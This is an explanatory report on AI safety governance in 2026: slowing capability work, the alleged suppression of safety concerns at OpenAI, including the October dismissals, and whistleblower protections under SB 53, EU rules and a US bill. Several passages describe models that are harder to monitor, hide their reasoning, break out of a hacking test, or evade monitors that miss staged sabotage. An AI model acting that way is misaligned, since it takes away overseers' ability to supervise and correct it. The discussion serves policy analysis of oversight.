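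The evidence from 2026 does not establish a general gap by any of these measures, but it supports a narrower worry about supervision. Astra was OpenAI's first model to reach the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability, and it was also harder to monitor than the model before it.

### Can safety be separated from capability?

Some researchers think differential progress is hopeless because safety and capability are the same thing. A model that misunderstands an instruction cannot follow it safely, and a model that makes fewer mistakes is both safer and more useful. Ren and colleagues describe an argument that aligning AI with human preferences means building more intelligent AI, because people prefer smarter answers. On this view, all successful safety research also makes AI more capable, which brings the next danger closer.

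The results on training from human feedback support this view, but other evidence counts against it as a general rule. The methods in Chen and colleagues' study reduced deception and other faults without improving the models' measured skills. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, reports that training aimed at safe behaviour reduced vulnerability by much more than would be expected from greater capability alone. Some safety work doesn't change the model at all. For example, OpenAI now monitors for misalignment whenever outside users have Astra use tools, which takes significant computing power but makes misbehaviour easier to catch. Methods that improve both safety and capability can still be worth having, provided that they help safety more.

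The commercial version of the argument is harder to answer. Better safeguards may let a company release a dangerous model sooner, and the sales then pay for a more capable one. OpenAI, for example, strengthened its protections against misuse for the release of Astra. Comparing test scores cannot reveal this effect, because it works through the company's decisions. A better safeguard widens the margin of safety only if the company keeps the extra protection rather than using it to justify a larger risk.

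### The case for slowing down

If safety research cannot go faster, companies can slow their capability research. An open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", urged this in July 2026, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did the same in a September essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". Freedom Bunker quotes him as adding that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". In November Pachocki proposed "common limits" for the industry, which companies could exceed only if they understood their models' behaviour well enough. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, supported him.

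In the pathogen model example, slowing capability research by a third would stretch the 30 months to 45. If safety research continued at the same speed, the margin would grow from 6 months to 21. The extra time would be especially useful for faults that take long experiments to find.

Withholding a model from the public doesn't necessarily slow capability progress. In August, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic had no plans to release a model it called Model 2, but was using it heavily for programming, work as an agent and generating data. Such a model can speed up research on its successor even if it is never released. Delaying training slows progress more directly. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that Anthropic put off the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security.

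The companies have not been consistent about when to slow down. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described OpenAI's decision to pause parts of its work on Astra as possibly the first public case of a developer slowing a model because of its hacking ability. Days later, Anthropic said it did not need to pause work on its own most capable models if it followed its safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Amodei called for a slower pace the next month. After Anthropic's stock market debut, he said that rapid development and safety do not necessarily conflict, as The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* reports. These positions are compatible if "pacing" means going quickly whenever the safeguards are ready, but the pace then depends on who decides that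 they are ready.

The main objection to slowing down is competition, particularly with China. President Donald Trump called the demands for a slowdown a "hoax" that would weaken the United States. The objection is strong if only one company slows down. Openly released models are only about four months behind, so a leader that stopped for six months might lose its lead to a less careful developer. The objection is weaker if rivals depend on copying the leader's answers, as American agencies allege several Chinese companies do, because those rivals would then slow down too. It is weakest against limits that bind everyone, although these would require governments and companies to check one another's training. Common limits could also protect today's leaders from competitors, so outsiders have reason to examine the details.

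Delay would also postpone the medical and scientific advances that the companies predict, if AI does bring them. And it could slow safety research, since Chen and colleagues needed a capable model to run their automated researchers. That is a good argument against giving up existing models, but a weaker one for hurrying to build the next. During a slowdown, researchers could still use Opus 4.8 to work on faults they already know about, but work on faults that appear only in more capable models would have to wait.

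How much a slowdown would help also depends on what limits safety research. If Pachocki is right that the industry's alignment work is already going as fast as it can, the case for giving researchers more time is stronger. If the main limit is a shortage of chips, a company could slow capability research and give the freed computing power to safety researchers.

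## Suppressed internal concerns

A company suppresses a safety concern when it keeps the concern from people who could act on it, or makes raising it so risky for staff that they stay quiet. This can be unintentional. For example, a manager who holds back a worrying note until after a launch has suppressed it, even if he only wanted to spare a busy executive.

Overruling an objection is different from suppressing it. OpenAI launched its GPT-4 Omni model in May 2024 although some employees objected to the timetable. Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it’s not silencing staff* (2024) reports that a company representative later said OpenAI had "squeezed" the safety tests into a week, while a spokesperson denied that it had cut corners. If the objections reached the executives who chose the date, those executives heard and overruled them, perhaps wrongly.

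A developer has good reason to forbid staff from publishing weights, customer data or training methods. But these rules suppress concerns when outsiders need the information to judge a danger and staff have no approved way to share it with anyone independent.

An engineer may voluntarily stay silent about a risk, even at a company that welcomes criticism, because they think the risk is small or assume a colleague has already reported it. Fear is the cause only if the engineer would have spoken up had there been no penalty, and outsiders can rarely find that out.

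The most contentious cases involve critics who broke, or may have broken, a real rule. Punishing them is suppression if the company would have only warned a less critical employee for the same conduct.

### Contracts that made criticism expensive

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that they had made this promise. Those who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the agreement, could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company that they had already earned. Employers often offer severance pay in exchange for such promises, but OpenAI was threatening to take back past pay.

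Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in April 2024 and refused to sign its non-disparagement agreement. He said the equity he expected to lose as a result made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

After the report, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the clause should never have been in its documents, and that he had not known about it. Vox then published company documents from 2023 that had his signature and gave OpenAI similar powers over vested equity. He may have signed them without noticing the terms. OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed an exit agreement. A spokesperson quoted by Press Herald said the company had voided the non-disparagement terms for all current and former employees in May 2024.

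OpenAI has said that it never took back any equity, but this is little evidence of how many people the clause silenced, because the company had no reason to take equity from those who stayed quiet.

Secrecy terms can also silence staff. A non-disclosure agreement restricts sharing confidential information, while a non-disparagement agreement restricts criticism, even when it is based on public facts. In July 2024 OpenAI whistleblowers said they had complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that the company's agreements were illegally restrictive and could penalise workers who took concerns to the government. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to approach any government agency. Senator Charles Grassley's staff had asked for the agreements, but OpenAI had not provided them by the start of August. The complaint remains an allegation, but if the agreements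 were harmless, OpenAI could have answered much of it by showing them to Grassley.

Kokotajlo was one of 13 current and former employees who published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", in June 2024. Eleven of them had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind. They wrote that AI companies "have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", as quoted in NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry*. VentureBeat reprinted the letter.

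The signatories asked companies to stop using contracts or earned equity to prevent criticism about risks, and to give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent body. They also wanted staff to be free to criticise in public as long as they protected trade secrets. The most contentious request was that companies should not punish someone who publishes confidential information about a risk after other routes have failed. The employee would often decide whether those routes had failed, which would make it hard for a company to plan its security.

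Six people signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. This suggests they feared retaliation, although some may just have wanted to avoid publicity.

### Control over papers, jobs and pay

Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on preparing for very advanced AI, left in October 2024. Fortune (2024) reports that he complained that OpenAI increasingly restricted what he could say in published research. Two months earlier, Kokotajlo had told Fortune of a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish work on the risks of advanced AI. He also said that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what was appropriate to publish.

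Two former employees with different jobs therefore described the same problem. But a company sometimes has a safety reason to hold back a paper, for instance if it explains how a model evades monitoring. A list of rejected papers, with the reason for each and the department that objected, would help distinguish such cases from those where the company was protecting its image. Brundage also left on fairly friendly terms, and he listed Altman among the people who had commented on drafts of his farewell essay.

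Managers can also exclude a critic from decisions by reassigning them. In July 2024 OpenAI removed Aleksander Madry as head of its Preparedness team and gave him a research job on AI reasoning. According to NBC Los Angeles, OpenAI said he would still do core safety work. Nobody has shown that the company moved him because he had raised an objection, so his case is weak evidence of suppression. But a reassignment can remove an objector from the meetings where executives decide on launches, and it leaves far less evidence than a dismissal.

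Pay discourages criticism even if no contract restricts it. Suppose an engineer has $3 million in shares that she will forfeit if the company dismisses her before they vest. If she thinks a public warning carries a 10% risk of dismissal, speaking costs her $300,000 on average, while nearly all the benefit goes to strangers. OpenAI's reversal in 2024 would not help her, because it covered only vested equity. Loyalty can also discourage criticism, because an employee who believes that her company is the most careful developer may keep quiet to avoid helping its rivals.

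### Leopold Aschenbrenner and Ryan Beiermeister

In April 2024 OpenAI fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner of its Superalignment team and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Silicon UK's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* mentions an internal investigation, but it was unclear at the time what the two were alleged to have leaked.

Aschenbrenner later gave his account in an interview, which the blogger Zvi summarises in *OpenAI #8*. He had written a memo warning that OpenAI needed to protect its weights and research secrets better, particularly from the Chinese Communist Party, and he shared it with the board after a serious security incident. HR gave him a formal warning for sharing it and called his worry about Chinese espionage racist and unconstructive. Before dismissing him, the company questioned him about his views on safety and his team's loyalty.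 He says OpenAI told him the memo was why he was dismissed rather than warned.

He said the leak was a brainstorming document on safety that he had sent to three outside researchers some months earlier, and Free Press Journal reports that he called it benign. OpenAI told the New York Times in July 2024 that it appreciated his concerns about security, that they had not led to his dismissal, and that it disagreed with many of his later claims about the company.

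OpenAI and Aschenbrenner agree that he raised security concerns and shared the document. They disagree about whether his concerns influenced the decision to fire him. The best evidence would be OpenAI's notes of the dismissal meeting, followed by how it treated other researchers who had sent similar documents to outsiders. If Aschenbrenner's account of the conversation is accurate, the firing was retaliation even if he also broke a rule.

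In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president for product policy, who had opposed a plan to allow erotic conversations in ChatGPT. The Wall Street Journal reported that the stated reason was sex discrimination against a male colleague. Beiermeister called the accusation "absolutely false", and OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised. To judge between these accounts, an outsider would need to see the complaint and the evidence behind it, and know whether anyone had complained before she opposed the plan. Her objection did not concern catastrophic risk, so the case is mainly relevant to how OpenAI treats senior staff who oppose a launch.

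### The dismissals of October 2026

Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang worked on safety and alignment at OpenAI. Before joining, Balesni and Korbak led the 2025 paper on monitoring models through their chains of thought, and Wang was a co-author. In the summer of 2026, Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni was campaigning for developers to agree not to build models whose reasoning people cannot read. Wang had signed the July open letter calling for slower development, and the three say she coined the term "pacing" for it.

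On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that GPT-6 Astra revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki called the report "confused". Within weeks OpenAI told its staff it was investigating a leak.

A later Wall Street Journal report, republished by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, gives the fullest account of what followed. OpenAI's security team questioned several employees, including the three researchers, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators suspected that the source was Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood Research member of the team that had studied the Hugging Face attack. They wanted to see the researchers' conversations with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging service. Some of those conversations were set to delete automatically. About a week later, the company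 called the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and dismissed them.

OpenAI dismissed the employees on 1 October, according to Free Press Journal. The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals the same day. OpenAI said at the time that the employees had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (quoted in Common Dreams, *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*).

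The three wrote to OpenAI's board members and safety committees and posted their letter on X on 8 October. Financial Express quotes them as denying that they had leaked to The Information or dealt with outsiders beyond the scope of their jobs. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside safety auditors, to preserve people's ability to monitor advanced models, and to let its researchers talk openly with other safety experts. They also wanted clear rules for such contacts, because the dismissals had left former colleagues afraid and unsure what was allowed.

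On X they described the reasons OpenAI had given them. Korbak wrote that it had objected to how he communicated with METR but had not said what he had done wrong. Balesni said the company had accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. Wang said it had dismissed her for opening an executive's email. OpenAI had once given her access to the inbox for recruitment work, and she said she had asked the IT staff to remove her access, but they never did. She opened a sensitive message by mistake and told the executive at once.

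OpenAI replied on 9 October in a statement that The Indian Express (2026) prints in full. The company said it had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described, and that the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". It agreed that the industry needed to preserve monitorability and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. In an internal memo of 7 October, a research leader had told staff that the company "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI also said that the three had violated its policies more than once, and not only in their dealings with an outside evaluator. It later referred to a "pattern of misconduct", quoted in The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

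Both sides agree that OpenAI dismissed the three after an internal investigation, that the three had openly raised safety concerns, and that Korbak's job included talking to METR. Korbak also acknowledges using Signal to talk to Greenblatt. The dispute is mostly about permission and motive.

| Disputed question | The researchers' answer | OpenAI's answer | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
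| Did they mishandle confidential information? | No. They never shared it with anyone outside the company | Yes, and more than once | The documents they sent and any surviving messages |
| Were their outside contacts permitted? | Yes. Balesni had authorisation to consult Greenblatt, and METR was part of Korbak's job | Signal was not an approved channel, though its use was not the only problem | The rules in force at the time and any approval from managers |
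| Why did Wang lose her job? | OpenAI told her it was for opening an executive's email | The access itself was not a problem, and she too broke information rules | The findings about her specifically |
| Was the real motive to punish critics? | Yes | No | The treatment of other staff who did the same things |

All three had voiced alarm in public, which looks suspicious but could have happened without retaliation. The leak inquiry concerned unreadable reasoning and contacts with a safety researcher, so it would probably have led to outspoken safety staff even if no executive minded their opinions. The dismissals should therefore not be compared with a random selection, in which the chance of all three being outspoken would be one in a thousand if a tenth of OpenAI's staff were equally outspoken. The other employees whom OpenAI questioned are a better comparison. The charge of retaliation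 would be much stronger if some of them had used Signal in the same way, had not criticised the company and kept their jobs.

Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, thinks the reasons given for the dismissals were probably pretexts, because they were weak and different for each person, yet OpenAI dismissed all three researchers at the same hour. This is suggestive, but a single investigation could have found that three people broke different rules. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, is also inclined to believe the researchers, but accepts that OpenAI may have legal and ethical reasons not to explain itself.

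OpenAI's account is weakest on Wang. If the company had no problem with her access to the inbox, it has not publicly explained what she did wrong. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information, and OpenAI has published no evidence that he or the three researchers did. The public evidence does not establish retaliation, but OpenAI holds nearly all the evidence that could rule it out. An independent lawyer could read the investigation file in confidence and publish only a conclusion. The researchers could help by consenting to the release of their own records. Balesni has already invited OpenAI to send them its specific concerns.

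Even a fair dismissal can deter other people from speaking up if they do not know the reason for it. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns, and Wang worries that employees will not tell auditors the truth. Both have an interest in saying so, but OpenAI's silence about the violations makes such fear reasonable. OpenAI could reduce the fear without discussing the three cases by publishing rules on what staff may share, with whom and by what means.

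The dismissals also drew attention in Congress. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 31 October, twenty House Democrats asked Altman to protect whistleblowers and to maintain OpenAI's pause on its models until independent oversight existed.

### How common is suppression?

Public resignations are the most visible evidence of suppressed concerns, but many of them are about other problems. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in 2024, he criticised underinvestment in his team's work, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that some AI researchers saw a meaningful chance of their products wiping out humanity. His warning was more about the technology than about any attempt to silence him.

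Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, gathered video testimonies from staff that same month. Testimonies can show how a company puts pressure on people, but not how often, because volunteers are not a random sample of employees. They may be angrier or more certain than their colleagues, or rich enough to risk their jobs. Anyone a company has silenced completely is missing from the evidence. If one developer has ten public critics and another has none, the second could be treating its staff better or frightening them more.

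No frontier developer appears to have published a staff survey that would answer the question. An outside body could run one without exposing anybody. Each employee would privately toss a coin. Those who got heads would answer "yes", and those who got tails would say truthfully whether fear had made them withhold a safety concern in the past year. If the true share is *p*, the expected share of "yes" answers is

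½ + ½*p*.

If 58% said "yes", *p* would be about 16%, but no individual "yes" would reveal that person's true answer. With 400 respondents the margin of error would be about 10 percentage points, small enough to distinguish a rare problem from a very common one. People would still have to trust the method, and the survey would miss those who had already left unless it was also sent to them.

There is also good evidence of open dissent. While employed at OpenAI, Balesni posted that AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. Korbak posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but very happy that he was allowed to say so. Wang counted 1,386 signatures on the July letter and guessed that this was 8% to 10% of all staff at frontier developers. About two months later, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the idea of pacing. The dismissed researchers themselves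 wrote that until October they "could raise safety concerns and disagree openly", according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*.

Employees have some power because, as Wiblin points out, companies fear that staff will conclude they work for the bad guys and leave. But that power is unequal. A well-known researcher can find another job in a week, while a junior engineer whose visa depends on her employer may say nothing.

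The evidence is strongest on OpenAI's exit agreements, because the company admitted that the clause existed and withdrew it. Those terms could have affected every departing employee, whereas the disputed dismissals involve only a few people. Nearly all the detailed cases come from OpenAI. It may treat critics worse than its rivals do, but journalists and former employees have also learned from its earlier scandals where to look and whom to contact.

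### Secrecy against openness

Staff who worry about safety often want more secrecy. Five people told Reuters that OpenAI employees had complained for years about lax security (The Indian Express, *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*). Anyone with access to the company's code could see technical details of many projects. The employees took their complaints to executives and the board, so nobody had silenced them, but some concluded that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security. One of Reuters' sources said the company moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August 2026.

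Aschenbrenner's memo made a similar complaint, and OpenAI dismissed him for sharing information. His complaint was consistent with his sharing information, since he wanted to keep secrets from spies but discuss risks with safety researchers. But a rule against disclosure forbids telling either group. OpenAI had reason to be strict in the autumn of 2026, when its staff found a hidden recorder in an executive conference room at about the time of the October dismissals. Nobody has connected the recorder to the dismissals.

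Suppose a worker at a frontier developer learns that the next model will do most of its reasoning without writing it down. Her managers believe new monitors will be adequate. She disagrees and messages an outside safety expert.

If she writes only that the monitors caught 40% of staged sabotage in early tests, down from 80% for the last model, the expert can tell that the problem is serious, and a rival who got hold of the message would learn almost nothing about how to build the model. Explaining the design as well may allow the expert to suggest a safer one, but it might also save the rival months of research.

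Test results are often enough to support a warning about a finished model. Before training starts there are no results, and the design may be the only evidence of danger. That is also when plans are easiest to change, but staff may not be allowed to share the design. Under Anthropic's policy on METR, staff should share information with METR's embedded evaluators, except in categories such as model architectures, which the company thinks are too likely to leak. An employee could therefore tell METR that monitors were failing but not describe the design that caused the failure.

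How much outside review adds to the risk of a leak depends on how many people already know the design. Suppose each employee who knows it has a 0.1% chance of leaking it in a given year, and each outside expert a 1% chance. If 500 employees know, the chance of a leak is about 39%, and telling five experts raises it only to 42%. If 20 employees know, the same five experts raise it from 2% to almost 7%. The risk of a leak is therefore a poor excuse for refusing outside review at a company with loose internal controls. It is a better one at a company that has restricted the design to a few people, though that company can still lower the risk by having the experts read the material on its own computers.

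If the worker had permission to consult the expert and left out the design, the company would have no good reason to dismiss her. If she sent the design without asking anybody to someone who had no duty to keep it secret, dismissal could be reasonable even if her warning was correct. A spy could claim the same motive, and good intentions would not undo the damage if a rival read the message. But the company would share the blame if it had given her nobody independent to approach. Balesni's account resembles the first case, since he says he had authorisation and removed the company's secrets from the proposal he shared. OpenAI's general accusation resembles the second, but the company has not publicly said which information it thinks was leaked.

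Disappearing messages make such cases harder to judge. Korbak calls them a basic security practice, and they do protect the contents if someone steals a phone, but they also destroy evidence that could show whether an employee acted honestly. An approved channel with encrypted records that only an independent reviewer could open would avoid much of this problem.

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors who will work with its staff. Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* explains that one of them, Apollo Research, can talk to employees but can publish information from those conversations only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. An employee can therefore warn an outsider without exposing trade secrets to the public.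 But if her word is the only evidence and OpenAI refuses to confirm it, the public may learn that Apollo left something out without learning what she said.

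## Legal protection and reporting channels for staff who warn

Apollo's agreement lets OpenAI's staff talk to an outside assessor, but it is a contract between two organisations. An employee who loses her job after such a conversation needs a law she can use herself. American law offers her little protection if what she reported was dangerous but legal.

### Why ordinary whistleblower law often fails

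Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report lawbreaking. That works fairly well in banking, where much of what an employee would want to report is already illegal. It works less well in AI, because a developer can often rush a model's safety tests, or train a model whose reasoning nobody can follow, without breaking any law.

The United States has no single whistleblower law, as Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) explain in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers warnings of a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but only from government employees. Laws for the private sector cover particular kinds of wrongdoing. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, for instance, protects staff of listed companies who report fraud against shareholders. It could protect an engineer at Anthropic, which is now listed, if she reported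 that the company had lied to investors about its safety tests, but not if she reported a danger that the company had described honestly.

Most state laws also protect only reports of lawbreaking, although New York's is broader. Sayidali and colleagues imagine an OpenAI employee who foresaw that a model might break out of its hacking test and told a government body beforehand. Because she would have been reporting a danger rather than a violation, it is unclear whether any law would have protected her.

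### Three sets of rules compared

California and the European Union now have rules that cover AI developers specifically, and the US Congress is considering a bill.

| | California's SB 53 | EU Whistleblower Directive, applied to the AI Act | US AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | In force for AI Act breaches since August 2026 | Pending in November 2026 |
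| Who is covered | All employees for breaches of SB 53, but only certain risk staff for dangers that break no law | Employees, contractors, job applicants, volunteers and others who learn of a breach through work | Current and former employees and independent contractors |
| What they may report | Breaches of SB 53 and catastrophic risks | Breaches of the AI Act, including very likely future ones | Breaches of federal law involving AI, poor responses to a danger, and security flaws that could allow theft |
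| Threshold of danger | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | None, but there must be a breach | "Substantial and specific" danger |
| To whom | The state's attorney general, federal authorities, managers, and certain colleagues who can investigate | The employer, national authorities and the AI Office, or the public under strict conditions | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers, and colleagues who can act |
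| Remedy | Damages, court orders and legal fees | Compensation and interim relief under each country's law | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages and legal costs |

SB 53's main weakness is the small number of people it protects when no law has been broken. Its definition of "covered employees", available on FindLaw, includes only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes the boundaries of this group as unclear. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* suggests that a good lawyer might get some contractors covered. Legislators narrowed the protection late in the process, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, and the final text leaves out many jobs.

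SB 53 gives strong protection to the staff it covers. Under its section on retaliation (available on FindLaw), an employee need only show that her warning was a contributing factor in her punishment. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the warning. She can also ask a court for a temporary order while the case continues, and the judge must consider whether her treatment would frighten other staff. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* objects that the law lacks a proper time limit and set of remedies. The law has no fixed formula for damages, although Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) advises employers that covered staff can sue for any harm they suffer.

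The EU directive, adopted in 2019, requires member states to protect people who report breaches of EU law in certain fields. Since 2 August 2026 it has also covered breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The directive counts conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule as a breach, even if the conduct is technically lawful. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, so neglecting a danger may be a breach. Having to report a breach is therefore less of an obstacle to protection than it would be in the United States. But the developers' duties concern models on the EU market, and the Act's preamble suggests an exception for some models that a company uses only internally.

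The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, opened an anonymous reporting channel in November 2025. For the channel's first eight months, the EU's whistleblower directive did not yet protect reports of AI Act breaches as such. Staff in the United States can also use the channel, but if they were fired for it, they probably could not use a European country's employment law to get their jobs back.

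### The American bill

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Congress in May 2025 with five co-sponsors from both parties. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* argues that the bill is better than SB 53 because it protects more people for a wider range of disclosures while safeguarding companies' legitimate interests. For example, the bill would protect a warning to managers about poorly guarded model weights, such as the one Leopold Aschenbrenner says he gave at OpenAI, but not a document sent to outside researchers.

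Under the bill, a worker would first complain to the Secretary of Labor. If she had no final decision after 180 days, she could take the case to a federal court, with a jury. The bill allows up to six years for the court case, but the initial complaint follows the procedure of an aviation law with a 90-day deadline, so a worker who waited a year to complain might be too late.

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups supported the bill in writing to the chairman of the Senate committee responsible for it. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In late September Grassley tried to pass his bill by unanimous consent, a quick procedure that any single senator can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500's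 *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

The sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill if the present Congress does not pass it before its term ends in early January 2027. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. On 1 December legislators were still arguing over what to add to the defence bill.

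Some supporters of the bill also fear that Congress will pass it in exchange for overriding the states' AI laws. A coalition letter published by Transparency International U.S. (2025) rejects any such deal because it would leave employees with fewer violations to report. The bill itself covers breaches of federal law but not state law. A researcher who told a federal agency that her employer had broken SB 53 would have to rely on California's protection unless the same facts also involved a danger or security flaw that the bill covers.

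### The companies' own channels

A law against retaliation usually helps an employee only after the company has punished her. If staff trust it, an internal reporting channel can get a danger fixed before anyone loses a job.

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to let covered employees report catastrophic risks anonymously inside the company. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation. It must also share reports and responses with its officers and directors at least every quarter, except anyone accused in the report. A quarterly schedule may be too slow. If an employee warns in early January about a model due for release in February, the directors may not hear of it until the end of March.

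The companies have also made their own promises. OpenAI has an anonymous hotline, and in October 2024 it published its policy on raising concerns. That same month, Anthropic promised in its safety policy that staff could report breaches of the policy anonymously, and that reports about the executive in charge of the policy could go to the board. Anthropic also promised not to use non-disparagement terms to discourage former employees from raising safety concerns publicly. OpenAI had dropped such terms in May.

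In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute reported that OpenAI was the only one of seven developers to have published its full whistleblowing policy, and that it had done so only after the press exposed its exit agreements. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit that advises staff at AI companies, runs a campaign called Publish Your Policies to get the others to publish theirs. A published policy lets an employee check who will read her report before she sends it. To show whether the channel works, a company would also have to publish how many reports it received, how long it took to answer them, and how many of the people who reported under their own names still worked there a year later.

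Company promises also bind less firmly than law because the company can usually rewrite them, and employees cannot rely on promises they don't know about. SB 53 requires developers either to post a notice of employees' rights in the workplace or to send everyone covered a written notice each year. *AI Whistleblowing Law*, a guide by Ganz and Koch (2026), recommends such notices, but the federal bill does not require them.

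### A danger that breaks no law

Suppose a researcher in San Francisco builds monitors for a large frontier developer. The company uses a new model only internally, to write code. The model does most of its reasoning without writing it down, and in tests the monitors miss most of the staged sabotage. She concludes that nobody can supervise the model. The company has broken no law and has kept to its published safety rules. Her proof is a document describing the model's design, which is a trade secret.

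A safety employee who believes that her company's monitors don't work could start by telling her manager. She is probably a covered employee under SB 53, because a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can be a critical safety incident. But to be protected, she needs reasonable cause to believe in a specific and substantial danger of a catastrophe, not just that the monitors don't work. She would have to explain how the model could, for instance, escape the company's control and attack hospital networks, killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. A colleague who trains the model and notices the same problem might have no protection under SB 53, because his job does not include managing such risks.

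The federal bill would cover them both and has a lower threshold. But it protects reports of a "failure to appropriately respond" to a danger, and the company may not have had a chance to respond when she first tells her manager. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, want Congress to delete the phrase. They say it would require whistleblowers to prove both the danger and the inadequate response, and would let a company defend itself by citing any cosmetic measure. They may overstate the burden, since the bill requires only that she reasonably believe the response was inadequate. But the phrase is least suited to early warnings, which come when a danger is easiest to fix.

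If she worked in the company's Paris office, the EU rules would probably not protect her, because the company has not broken the AI Act and uses the model only internally. They could protect her if the company were about to release the model in Europe and she had good reason to think the release would breach the Act.

If the manager does nothing and she goes to a regulator, SB 53 protects a report to California's attorney general or a federal authority on the same conditions as before, and the company cannot use a confidentiality contract to stop her. Handing over the design document is riskier. A separate federal law gives people immunity for passing a trade secret to an official in confidence, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law, and she suspects none. The bill would override confidentiality contracts, but it protects only "lawful" acts, so the company could argue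 that copying the document was unlawful. She would be safer describing the test results, telling the official that the document exists, and letting the official request it from the company.

Her protection may also depend on which agency she warns. CAISI, the American government body that tests AI models, has the expertise to understand her warning, and it seems to count as a federal authority under SB 53. It may not qualify under the federal bill, which refers to regulatory officials and to regulatory and law enforcement agencies, because its work is testing.

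She might prefer to tell an outside evaluator such as METR, which could judge the evidence better than most officials. Neither SB 53 nor the bill protects her if she does, and the EU rules have no separate category for private evaluators. She would depend on the company's permission, and Anthropic's policy on METR, for example, excludes model architectures. The AI Whistleblower Initiative's Third Opinion service lets staff anonymously ask independent experts questions without revealing confidential information. She could ask how serious it is when monitors miss most staged sabotage, though the expert might need to know more about the design to answer well.

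Telling a journalist is the employee's riskiest choice. SB 53's list of recipients does not include the public, although Tech Policy Press describes the law as protecting covered employees who warn the public. The bill's list does not include the press either. The company could dismiss her and sue her over the trade secret. The EU directive does protect public disclosure in some circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act within three to six months or the danger to the public is imminent or obvious. It also protects someone who reveals a trade secret if she reasonably believed this was necessary to expose a breach. In this case there is no breach to expose, so even the EU rules would probably not protect her.

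### False alarms and exposed secrets

A law against retaliation only bars a company from punishing an employee who had reasonable grounds for her concern. Companies can object that such laws would encourage mistaken warnings, since an employee may see only part of the evidence, but the laws do not require anyone to delay a launch because of a warning.

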